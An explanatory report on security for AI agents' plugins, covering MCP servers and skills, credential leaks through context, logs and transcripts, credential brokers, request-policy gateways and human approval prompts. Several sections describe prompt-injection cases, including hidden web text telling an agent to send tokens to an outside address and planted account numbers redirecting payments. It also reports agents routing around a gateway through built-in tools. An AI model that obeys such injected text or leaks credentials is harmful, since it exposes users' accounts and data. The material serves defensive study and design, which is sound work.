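# Secrets, Sandboxes and Plugin Supply Chains in AI Agent Development

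## What agent plugins are and whose authority they use

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a shell command or a request to an online service, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. A plugin is any third-party add-on that gives an agent a new ability. For example, a plugin can let an agent query a company's database or teach it a team's steps for releasing software. An agent usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can open that person's files and use their secrets. Secrets, also called credentials, are the API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys that grant access to whoever holds them.

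Software engineers have worked for decades on leaked secrets, programs with more access than they need, and tampered libraries. Agents have these problems too, but here the program with the access also follows written instructions, some of them from strangers.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to take a coat to New York. The host is the application the user is using, perhaps a code editor or a command-line program. It assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before its next step, and carries out whatever the model chooses.

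Many hosts reach plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The current specification's section on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as its example. The host requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it takes. For `get_weather`, the only argument is a location. The host adds this list to the context, along with its own standing instructions and the user's question. The model reads the context and writes a short structured message that names `get_weather` and the location "New York". The model only produces text, so the plugin hasn't run yet. The host forwards the message, the weather plugin runs its code and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy), and the host adds that line to the context. The model then reads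 the context again and may answer the user or choose another tool. A coding agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it stops.

A tool call may run without a person watching. The specification recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to refuse a call and that the user see its inputs before they are sent. It prescribes no particular interface for either.

### What runs, where, and under which account

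A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to an agent. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, local servers typically run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the host application over standard input and output, while remote servers run on the service's infrastructure and respond over HTTP. Where a server runs determines whose rights it has. A local server is a downloaded program that the host starts, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises hosts to warn users that it runs with the host's privileges. A remote server runs under its operator's account and cannot open the user's local files, but it may hold a token that lets it act for the user on another service, such as a calendar or code repository.

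One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. The principle limits what the host sends, but not which files a local server can open on the disk by itself. If the host saves conversations as ordinary files, a local server can read those too.

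A skill is a folder that contains plain-language instructions for the agent in a file named SKILL.md, and often scripts as well. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent uses one. The model reads SKILL.md, finds a documented command with blanks, and fills them in from the user's request or a document. A host such as Anthropic's Claude Code then runs the command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and adds whatever the script prints, including error messages, to the model's context.

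Only 44.3% of the 48,682 skills that Li and colleagues collected contained executable code, and the rest were prose. A prose skill can still cause an agent to run commands, because an agent with a shell can write them itself after reading the instructions.

| Plugin | What runs | Where | Under whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | The server program and the libraries it loads | The user's machine | The user's |
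| Remote MCP server | The operator's program | The operator's machines | The operator's, plus any token the user has granted |
| Skill with scripts | The scripts, which the agent starts from its shell | The machine where the agent works | The user's |
| Skill without scripts | Commands that the model writes after reading the skill | The machine where the agent works | The user's |

Authors often want to ship a skill and an MCP server together, and until recently they had to repackage the pair for every host. AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel introduced Agent Plugins 1.0 on 6 August 2026 to address this. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes it as an open standard for one installable package. Google joined as a maintainer the same day. In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026), Harald Kirschner,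 a maintainer of the standard, gives the example of a deployment assistant whose skill explains how an organisation prepares a release and rolls it back, and whose MCP server connects the agent to the deployment platform. He lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as compatible hosts, but not Claude Code.

Under the Agent Plugins specification, a bundle is a directory with a manifest called `plugin.json`, a folder of skills and a file that lists MCP servers. A host must reject any packaged file whose path leads outside the bundle's directory. This is only a check on packaging; in the specification's words, the rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". A sandbox is a limit on what a process can reach, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. Once a bundled server starts, it can open whatever the user's account can open. The host may also pass its own environment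 variables to the server. These are named values that a program hands to the programs it starts, and developers often keep API keys in them.

Version 1.0 leaves most questions of trust to each host. Kirschner lists permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, updates, signatures and the publisher's identity among the matters the standard does not cover. A bundle that runs in a sandbox on one host may therefore run without one on another, and nothing in the bundle shows the difference.

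A marketplace is a public registry where people find and install plugins. Installation mostly copies files, and the copied code takes effect later, when a host runs it. Li and colleagues counted 17,130 authors on ClawHub in March 2026 and call it the largest public skill marketplace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, instead call SkillsMP the largest. They found 170,226 skills there in February, including historical as well as active ones. At this scale, no user can know more than a tiny fraction of the authors.

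### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Operating systems generally give a program all the rights of the account that starts it, even if no one granted those rights for the task. Researchers call this ambient authority. Chen and colleagues apply the term to skills, which gain access to environment variables, cloud credential files and the network as soon as they run locally. For example, a skill that converts images between formats needs only to read one file and write another, but with ambient authority its script can also read the user's cloud credentials and send them anywhere.

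The standard answer is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and security courses still teach. A program gets only the access its task needs, so the image converter would get one folder and no network access. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance gives plugin developers nearly the same rule, which is to request only the scopes, storage access and network permissions the plugin needs.

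Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object against the current permissions. In an example from the MCP specification, a shopping server creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. If the server treats the identifier as proof of ownership, anyone who obtains it can alter the basket. A server that follows the specification's advice checks on each call that the basket belongs to the caller.

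Approval prompts in a host fall short of complete mediation. The host can check every MCP tool call, because each call passes through it, but not the files that a local server opens while answering the call. A user who approves "convert this image" has approved a message to a program, and from then on only the operating system can check what the program accesses.

Norm Hardy described a different failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write into a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. People who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. Someone gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no right to change. The compiler overwrote the billing records. It had both its own rights and its user's, and no way to apply only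 the user's rights to a file name the user supplied. A confused deputy is any program with legitimate power that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that power.

The protocol's security guidance describes a modern case. Some MCP servers act as proxies that connect many clients to one outside service under a single fixed identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent screen on later requests. An attacker who registers a new client with the proxy can then use the old approval to gain access in the user's name. The proxy can prevent this by keeping its own record of which clients each user has approved and asking the user before it forwards a request from a new one. Version 2026-07-28 of the protocol deprecated the kind of registration that makes this attack possible, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

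### Where the agent differs from ordinary software

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Li and colleagues show one form of it with a travel skill that tells the agent to copy a city name from the page it is reading into a command. The attacker's page includes, along with the city name, text that a shell interprets as a separate command. The agent copies all of it, and the shell runs the attacker's command before the skill's code starts. The skill's author made no mistake here. The host could have prevented the attack by passing the value to the skill without using a shell.

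Often the attacker does not need a shell's quirks and can write a request to the agent on the page in English. The agent is then a confused deputy with the user's full rights, and it is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. Engineers can change a compiler so that each file name comes with the rights of whoever supplied it. But a language model receives the host's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched page as one run of text, and no developer has found a dependable way to make it treat part of that text only as data. OpenAI tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers.

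Combining plugins increases the risk. One server may give the agent access to private files, another may fetch pages from the open web, and a third may send messages out. Each is harmless enough alone. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' blog (2026) attributes the risk to the whole session rather than to any one server, since users routinely mix tools from several. Reviewing plugins one at a time therefore misses it.

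The rest of the exposure comes from the software supply chain, which is an older problem. A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches the user: the libraries it depends on, directly or indirectly, the people and accounts that publish them, and the build machines and registries in between. Installing a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, lets a stranger's code run with the user's own rights, and so does running a local MCP server.

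Li and colleagues point out that developers write and review the calls into a traditional package, whereas an agent selects a skill, builds its arguments, runs it and processes the output on its own. A plugin's text influences the agent's decisions. The weather server's tool description can be in the context, alongside the descriptions of every other plugin's tools, even when nobody asks about the weather. SKILL.md can also influence what the agent does. Claude Code does not run a skill's install script automatically, but if SKILL.md contains an installation command, the model may read it and issue the command itself.

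It is less clear how much attackers rely on text alone. Chen and colleagues studied 17,022 skills and found that 3.1% of the credential leaks worked through natural language alone, with no executable code. For 76.3%, an analyst had to read the description and the code together to find the leak. So most of the leaks they found still involved code. The text-only share is probably an undercount, because the search excluded every skill that contained none of its keywords, such as "token" and "password".

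### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker who writes a malicious plugin controls its code and text from the start and only has to persuade someone to install it. Chen and colleagues confirmed 83 malicious skills in their sample.

An attacker can hijack a trusted plugin that people already use by taking over a maintainer's account, a build system or a server. Remote servers are easier to exploit in one respect. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote server's operator can change its tool descriptions at any moment without any action by the user, while a local server changes only when the user installs an update. Users can inspect what changed when they update, though Schneider thinks few do.

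An attacker who only writes content the agent reads starts with much less control. In the study by Li and colleagues, this attacker cannot alter the skill, the registry, the user's request or the model, and can only plant text in a web page, document or email. But the skill's code is public, so the attacker can read it and tailor the text to it. Screening for malicious plugins will not find this attacker, because every plugin on the machine may be benign.

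Someone who steals a credential may not need the agent. Chen and colleagues found 107 skills whose developers had written a secret into the published code, where anyone who downloads the skill can copy it. A thief with a working key can send requests from another computer, and a sandbox around the agent can't block them. If a maintainer uses that key to publish updates, the thief can hijack a trusted plugin.

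## How secrets leak through an agent's context, logs and files

An agent's ordinary work leaves copies of keys in places that few users check. Some come from carelessly written plugins. Others appear when a user pastes a key into a prompt or the agent runs a command whose output includes one.

### Where the secrets sit

A program passes the keys in its environment variables to the programs it starts. If a developer sets a cloud key in a terminal and starts an agent there, the key reaches the agent, the shell it opens, the tests it runs in that shell and any installer that the tests call.

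Developers often keep the same values in a text file named `.env` in the project folder. Any program the agent starts can open that file with the user's permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a scenario in which a code-formatting server reads the source files it should format and also collects `.env` files from their parent folders.

Plugins often need their own keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Users often put these keys in the host's configuration file. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, users of its coding agent, Codex, can write a server's environment variables and fixed HTTP headers into that file, or name a variable that holds the token. Naming a variable is safer when people share the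 file. Teams commit Claude Code's `.mcp.json` to the repository so that everyone gets the same servers, so Anthropic advises them to refer to a variable there instead of writing the value. This keeps the key out of the repository, but the server still receives it when it starts.

Command-line tools store logins as well. After a developer signs in to a cloud provider's tool, it typically keeps a token in the home directory and reuses it for later commands. Agent hosts add their own files. One such host is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and reach through chat apps. Its *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's data folder may contain secrets, including WhatsApp credentials, model-provider logins and the tokens that MCP servers use.

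A host may also copy secrets to a new place on its own. By default, Codex saves a snapshot of the shell environment to speed up repeated commands. Vaughan (2026) warns in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that these snapshots hold API keys in plain text. Codex can withhold variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN from the commands it starts, but Vaughan points out that this filter misses database connection strings, which often include a password.

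Build runners are machines that automatically test and publish software after each change, so they tend to hold the keys for publishing and deployment. For its yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack through software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets. Build runners made up 59% of the machines, and 44% of all the machines held more than ten secrets each.

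### Five stages from a stray secret to damage

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide the path of a leak into introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work at Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials, but these stages apply with or without such a product.

Introduction happens when a reusable secret enters a prompt, a source file or a plugin's configuration. Users often introduce secrets themselves. In the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of 230,935 agent sessions, the most common form of leak is a user pasting the contents of a `.env` file into the prompt, typically with a short request to continue a failed run.

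Propagation is the later copying of a secret into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the logs of 45 coding sessions on one developer's workstation and found credential-like strings in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records came from users' prompts, while 654 came from the agent's own messages and 628 from the arguments it passed to tools. The 208 most certain matches contained only five distinct tokens, so a few secrets had been copied many times. One developer's logs are not enough to estimate how often others leak secrets.

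The trigger is whatever makes the model disclose or misuse the secret. Prompt injection is the best studied, but an ordinary mistake is enough, such as attaching a configuration file to a public bug report. In the execution stage, someone uses the secret, and the damage depends on what the secret permits. Persistence means a thief can keep using the secret long after the session ends, until it expires or its owner revokes it.

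Kenney and colleagues argue that a system can be designed to rule out the introduction and propagation stages by keeping every reusable key out of the model's context and the agent's runtime. The later stages need other measures, because an agent that holds no key can still call a destructive operation it has permission to use.

### A token printed for debugging

Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace skill whose script printed an access token and a refresh token to the console. An access token typically gives access to an account for a short time, and a refresh token is used to get new access tokens. Developers print such values to check that a login has worked, then forget to remove the line. On the developer's own machine, the tokens appear in a terminal and scroll out of view.

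When an agent runs a script that prints tokens, the tokens enter its context, and the user may never look at that line of the output. The agent then sends them to the model's provider with every further request in the session. Anthropic states that its standard retention period for commercial customers of Claude Code is 30 days.

The host also writes the output to disk. Claude Code keeps session transcripts in unencrypted files for 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript, protected only by file permissions. If the team uses a tracing service to record the agent's steps, that service may hold another copy that colleagues can open on a dashboard.

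An hour later, the user asks the agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to send any tokens it has seen to an outside address. The printed line is still in the context, so the model can comply. Chen and colleagues confirmed in a sandbox that injected content could extract the tokens from this skill. Whoever has the refresh token can usually keep renewing access until the account's owner revokes it.

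The skill's author could have prevented this by deleting the print statement. The host could have prevented it by removing credentials from the output before adding it to the context, as both Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend. Cleaning only the log files would not have helped, since the model would still have had the tokens.

Some leaks involve no plugin. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line included an API key as a fallback value, so the key entered the transcript with the list.

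### How many skills print secrets

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on SkillsMP. They used a keyword search and an analysis of the code and descriptions to narrow these to 3,156 that seemed to mishandle a credential, for example by passing it to a log or a network call. They ran each remaining skill under Claude Code in its own container, with fake keys in the environment variables, the configuration files and the skill's login settings. Each key carried a marker that let them trace a leak to one skill.

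The study ran every skill three times with an ordinary request and three times with content containing an injected instruction to reveal the key. A skill went to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one injected run. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 flagged skills and judged 907 harmless because these sent a key only where their documentation said they would.

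That left 520 leaking skills with 1,708 issues. Of these skills, 437 (84%) leaked secrets through negligence, and the rest were malicious. The negligent skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 were secrets in console logs, debugging output or API responses, across 352 skills. Another 249 were secrets that developers had written into published files, and 110 were secrets in exposed places such as command-line arguments. In the remaining five, the skill left a secret on disk, in one case by writing a private signing key to a shared temporary folder.

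Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages for 72% of the cases with hardcoded secrets. They suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits. But they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so the 72% may only reflect how often people now use AI to write skills.

Li and colleagues searched all of ClawHub for skills that print secrets to the console. They used automated analysis to trace credentials from where the code reads them to where it prints, which flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of these, the lines around the print statement contained further evidence of a credential. One researcher read all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks. The team then checked 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that lacked such evidence, found six leaks, and estimated about 125 in that group.

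| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | SkillsMP, February 2026, including historical skills | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Skills covered | Random sample of 17,022 | All 48,682 |
| Method | Static filter, sandbox runs with fake keys, manual review | Static code tracing, manual review |
| What counts | Credentials in console logs, debugging output or API responses, including leaks that appear only under injection | A genuine secret value that reaches the console; variable names, masked previews and host names do not count |
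| Leaking skills | 352 (2.1%) | 22 confirmed (0.05%); about 147 (0.3%) with the estimate |

The confirmed rate on SkillsMP is more than 40 times the rate on ClawHub. Much of that gap comes from different rules for what counts as a flaw. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 passed the ordinary test and failed only when tested with injected text requesting the key. In some of those runs, the agent may have read the fake key from its own environment, which Li and colleagues would not count as a flaw in the skill. Only 85 of the 437 skills are outside the logging group, so at least 152 of the 352 logging skills failed only under injection. Between 115 and 200 logging skills therefore leaked in ordinary use, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the sample. The same split is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution.

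The rate is then two to four times the 0.3% estimated for ClawHub. The test method could explain some of the difference since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, running a skill reveals secrets that appear only at run time. The two marketplaces may also differ, and neither study can separate these causes.

A reasonable reading is that between 3 and 12 in every 1,000 skills print a secret during ordinary use. The risk per skill is low, but someone who installed 20 skills at random would have a 6% to 21% chance of getting at least one that does. The 73.5% that Chen and colleagues report for logging is a share of the negligent issues, so it doesn't measure how many skills are affected.

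### Scanning, redaction and revocation

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many providers make their keys easy to find by starting them with a fixed prefix, such as AKIA for an AWS access key. Some scanners also test whether a key still works. Teams usually run a scanner before a developer commits a change and again in the automatic build checks. OpenClaw's developers scan their repository for private keys in both places. When they check a proposed change, they use the scanner from the existing code, so a contributor can't weaken the scanner in the same change that adds a key.

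In its latest yearly report, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. This is a vendor's count and depends on what the company's detectors recognise. The growth rate also depends on a revised baseline. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million for 2024, as Kenney and colleagues note, but the new report's chart shows 21 million. Against the original figure, the rise is about 21%. Public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell either way.

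GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets includes 24,008 different ones in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. The company partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to paste keys into the file. It also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. That comparison does not show whether the tool, the developers or the type of project explains the higher rate.

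A repository scan finds only secrets saved in the repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security research on AI-assisted programming, points out that an agent can also leak a secret through temporary output that is never stored in a form a scanner can read. According to the review, no benchmark yet measures such leaks under realistic working conditions.

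In redaction, the host replaces each secret with a placeholder before it writes the text to a log or sends it on. OpenClaw redacts logs and transcripts, and users can add patterns but cannot turn redaction off. Like a scanner, a redaction tool misses any format its rules do not cover. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, has rules for 14 kinds of key. Three of them originally matched any string of the right length and type, so they would also have removed commit hashes and other harmless identifiers. An agent that loses a commit hash may be unable to identify the version it is working on.

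When Xia and Park replaced paths and secrets with generic labels, four models completed only 2.5% of 200 synthetic tasks, against 93.5% to 100% with the original text. Much of that loss probably came from the missing file paths, which a tool that removes only credentials would leave alone. Models completed more of the tasks with placeholders that name the type of value, but 23.5% of 852 planted credentials still leaked because some keys were split up or embedded in other text. Xia and Park's tool replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format and keeps track of its variants. It exposed none of the 852 credentials, and models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. Real sessions would probably be harder, since the researchers planted the keys themselves.

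Deleting a leaked secret is not enough, because copies can remain elsewhere. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, and other people may have copied the repository. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies that other people control. Local copies are hard to remove too. Claude Code has a command that deletes a project's transcripts, but Anthropic warns that the command leaves behind any memory dumps made for debugging, which contain the whole conversation and any credentials the process held.

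Revoking a leaked key at the service that issued it makes every copy useless at once, including those in forks and transcripts and any that a thief has taken. The owner should therefore revoke the key before cleaning up the copies. However, when GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked. It attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a key will break a system that depends on it.

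## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach with a broker

Revoking a stolen key stops further damage, but the thief may already have used it. A credential broker makes secrets harder to steal. It is a trusted program outside the agent's sandbox that adds the secret to an outgoing request, so the agent never holds it and cannot print it, log it or give it away.

### How a brokered request travels

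Suppose an agent needs the list of open issues in a private GitHub repository. The user has already stored a GitHub token with the broker and recorded the address it is for, `api.github.com`. Kenney and colleagues call this record a connector. In Corvic's vault, the connector also specifies which request header carries the secret. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

The agent names the GitHub connector and writes a request for the issues without a token. The broker compares the request's destination with the connector's address. If they match, the broker adds the token, sends the request to GitHub and returns the response. Depending on the product, it either sends requests to other sites without the token or blocks them. The broker should also remove any copy of the token from the response, because some services repeat the request's headers in error messages.

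Web traffic is normally encrypted between the program and the service, so a broker in between could not add anything to it. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes how Vercel's firewall gets around this. The firewall creates a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that programs use to recognise websites) for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. The firewall can then decrypt a request to a configured address, add the header and open a new encrypted connection to the real service. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar feature in April.

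### Why a secrets manager is not enough

Many companies already keep their keys in a secrets manager, which stores them encrypted and releases each one only to programs that prove their identity. Agents can use one too. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault lets an agent retrieve secrets with an identity document issued to its program. The company doesn't have to leave a vault password on the agent's machine, and it can replace a key in one place.

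When an agent fetches a key from a secrets manager, the key still ends up in the agent's process. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that secrets managers assume the program asking for the key is trustworthy. A payroll program uses a database password only as its programmers wrote it to, but an agent with the same password may also follow an injected instruction to post it somewhere.

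A broker can still use a secrets manager as its store. What matters is that the value goes to the broker and no further.

### Testing Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues define four properties that a tester can check from inside the sandbox without special access. They tested Corvic's vault for these properties on 27 September 2026.

| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The secret cannot be observed | Code in the sandbox cannot find the secret in its environment, its files or its own requests | No credential in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations or the headers the code had prepared |
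| The secret is bound to one destination | The vault adds it only to requests for the connector's address | GitHub accepted a call; three sites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no credential; OpenAI's API reported missing authentication |
| There is no ambient cloud identity | The sandbox has no cloud login of its own that could replace the vault | Requests to the AWS and Google services that issue such logins timed out |
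| The lifecycle is managed centrally | Administrators control each connector in one place, and the sandbox sees its status but not its secret | No separate test reported |

The test consisted of 16 probes in seven domains, such as environment variables, files and cloud logins. The researchers wrote down the expected outcome of each probe beforehand, and all 16 matched. The GitHub call was the positive control and had to succeed. Other probes were negative controls, which called sites that must not receive a credential. Both kinds are necessary because a sandbox with no network connection would pass every negative control, and a vault that sent its keys to every site would pass the positive one.

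One connector, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, FRED, did not work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that a vault can hold a key safely and still send it in the wrong part of the request. The researchers scored function separately from security, so it does not count against the 16.

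The product's developers tested it in their own account and describe the sample as small. They did not test redirects, which could cause a carelessly built broker to send a key meant for an approved site to a different one. They also did not test an approved site that an attacker had taken over. The probes were fixed scripts, so the tests did not include a hijacked agent trying to get the key.

Jin and colleagues tested their own broker, CapSeal, under conditions closer to an attack. When prompts pressed the agent to reveal an API key, the key leaked every time in the two setups that gave it to the agent, and never with CapSeal. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The researchers also tried to make the agent use a credential on the wrong site or for a forbidden command. This failed even in the setups without a broker, so the results support the claim that a broker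 hides keys but don't show how well its limits on use hold up.

### Docker's credential proxy

Docker Sandboxes run each coding agent in its own microVM, a small virtual machine. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that handles the agent's outgoing requests. The proxy identifies the service from the request's destination, without the agent naming a connector, then looks up the key on the host and overwrites the authorization header. Inside the sandbox, a dummy value such as `proxy-managed` replaces the key, because some agents will not start if the key's variable is empty.

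The user can keep the real key in the operating system's keychain or have the proxy fetch it from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager. Third-party kits, which are packages that add an agent or a tool to the sandbox, need the user's approval for each credential and for the domains that may receive it. In an automated build, where nobody can give that approval, the sandbox starts without the credential.

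Docker's documentation describes gaps in the proxy's protection. The proxy adds keys only to encrypted requests. A kit can turn off the protection for OAuth, a common login protocol, and receive the real login tokens. The proxy searches responses for the values of user-defined secrets and masks them, even in several encoded forms, but it can miss a secret that a service has split across separate fields.

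SSH, the protocol developers use to log in to servers and often to push code, is a harder case. By default, Docker forwards the user's SSH agent, a helper program that signs login requests with the user's private keys, into the sandbox. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask for a signature. Jin and colleagues rejected this design because an attacker who can use the helper hardly needs the key. CapSeal runs the SSH command itself, and only if the server, the user name and the start of the command match what the AI agent was granted. Existing tools built around a forwarded SSH agent need changes to work with CapSeal.

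### The harm an agent can do without a key

If the stored GitHub token permits deleting repositories, a hijacked agent can send a delete request to the right address and the broker will add the token, which makes the broker a confused deputy too.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault does not change what a token permits. The scores are their own judgements, not measurements. A narrower token helps, but providers' permission settings are often broader than a single task requires.

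Models can refuse harmful requests, but not reliably. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times per model. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios in which a model never attempted the dangerous call ranged from 38% to 100%, and was 50% for the most expensive model. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend checking each request's host, method, path and volume in ordinary code outside the model, where text in the context cannot change the rules.

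### Rules on host, method, path and volume

A host rule limits which addresses the agent can contact. It is easy to write but coarse, since one host may serve both harmless and destructive requests. A finer rule can also check a web request's method, such as GET to read or DELETE to remove, and the path that identifies the item. Docker's *Policy concepts* explains how a rule can allow GET requests to part of a service and block the rest. Users have to add such rules themselves. The Balanced preset, which Docker's *Local policy* recommends as a starting point, allows access to whole hosts, including common code-hosting sites. NVIDIA's agent sandbox also checks which program is making the connection, so permission for one tool does not extend to a script the agent has just downloaded.

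These rules take work to maintain, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply them. If a connection needs such a check and Docker's proxy cannot inspect it, Docker blocks the connection, which can break legitimate programs. The method and path also don't always show what a request does, because some services accept every request, whether it reads or deletes, as a POST to a single path. CapSeal therefore also compares the request body with an approved format, which someone must write for each service.

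Even a request in the right format can send money to the wrong account. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, while a planted message supplies a different account number. The tool and the amount are correct, and only the source of the account number is wrong. The system uses a separate model, which sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, to write a list of permissions before the task starts. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list, including where its values came from.

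On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by two percentage points, and runs took 1.63 times as long. Attacks that spread their instructions over many steps still succeeded 20% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. In some of these attacks, false entries in the agent's records made a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model approved it.

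Fixed lists are simpler but can be stricter than users want. In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known recipients and blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this small test the list reduced task completion without reducing the number of successful attacks.

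Volume limits cap how many requests an agent can make or how much data it can send. They reduce the damage from a runaway loop or a bulk export. They also interrupt legitimate bulk jobs, and they don't prevent a disastrous deletion that takes a single request.

These checks work only on traffic that passes through them. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools enabled, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. A broker closes much of this gap because a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key. It does not help with actions that need no key, such as deleting local files. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that controls on web traffic and server processes can cover paths that checks on tool calls miss.

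### Asking a person before irreversible actions

Some actions need a person's approval, such as paying a recipient for the first time. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for money transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, privilege changes, bulk exports, expensive calls and changes to production systems. An approval should cover one exact action. In Docker's system, approving an MCP call allows only that call, but approving a network destination leaves it open until the user removes the rule.

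Approval prompts depend on people's attention, which runs out quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

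Approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, does not show what the script will do.

Better approval prompts help, up to a point. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the prompt shows where the file came from.

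Participants approved 55% of the harmful requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% when the prompt showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps. The second prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a plain log of the same facts, participants approved 32.5% of the harmful requests, and the study was too small to show that the second prompt was better than the log. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably made participants more alert than Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

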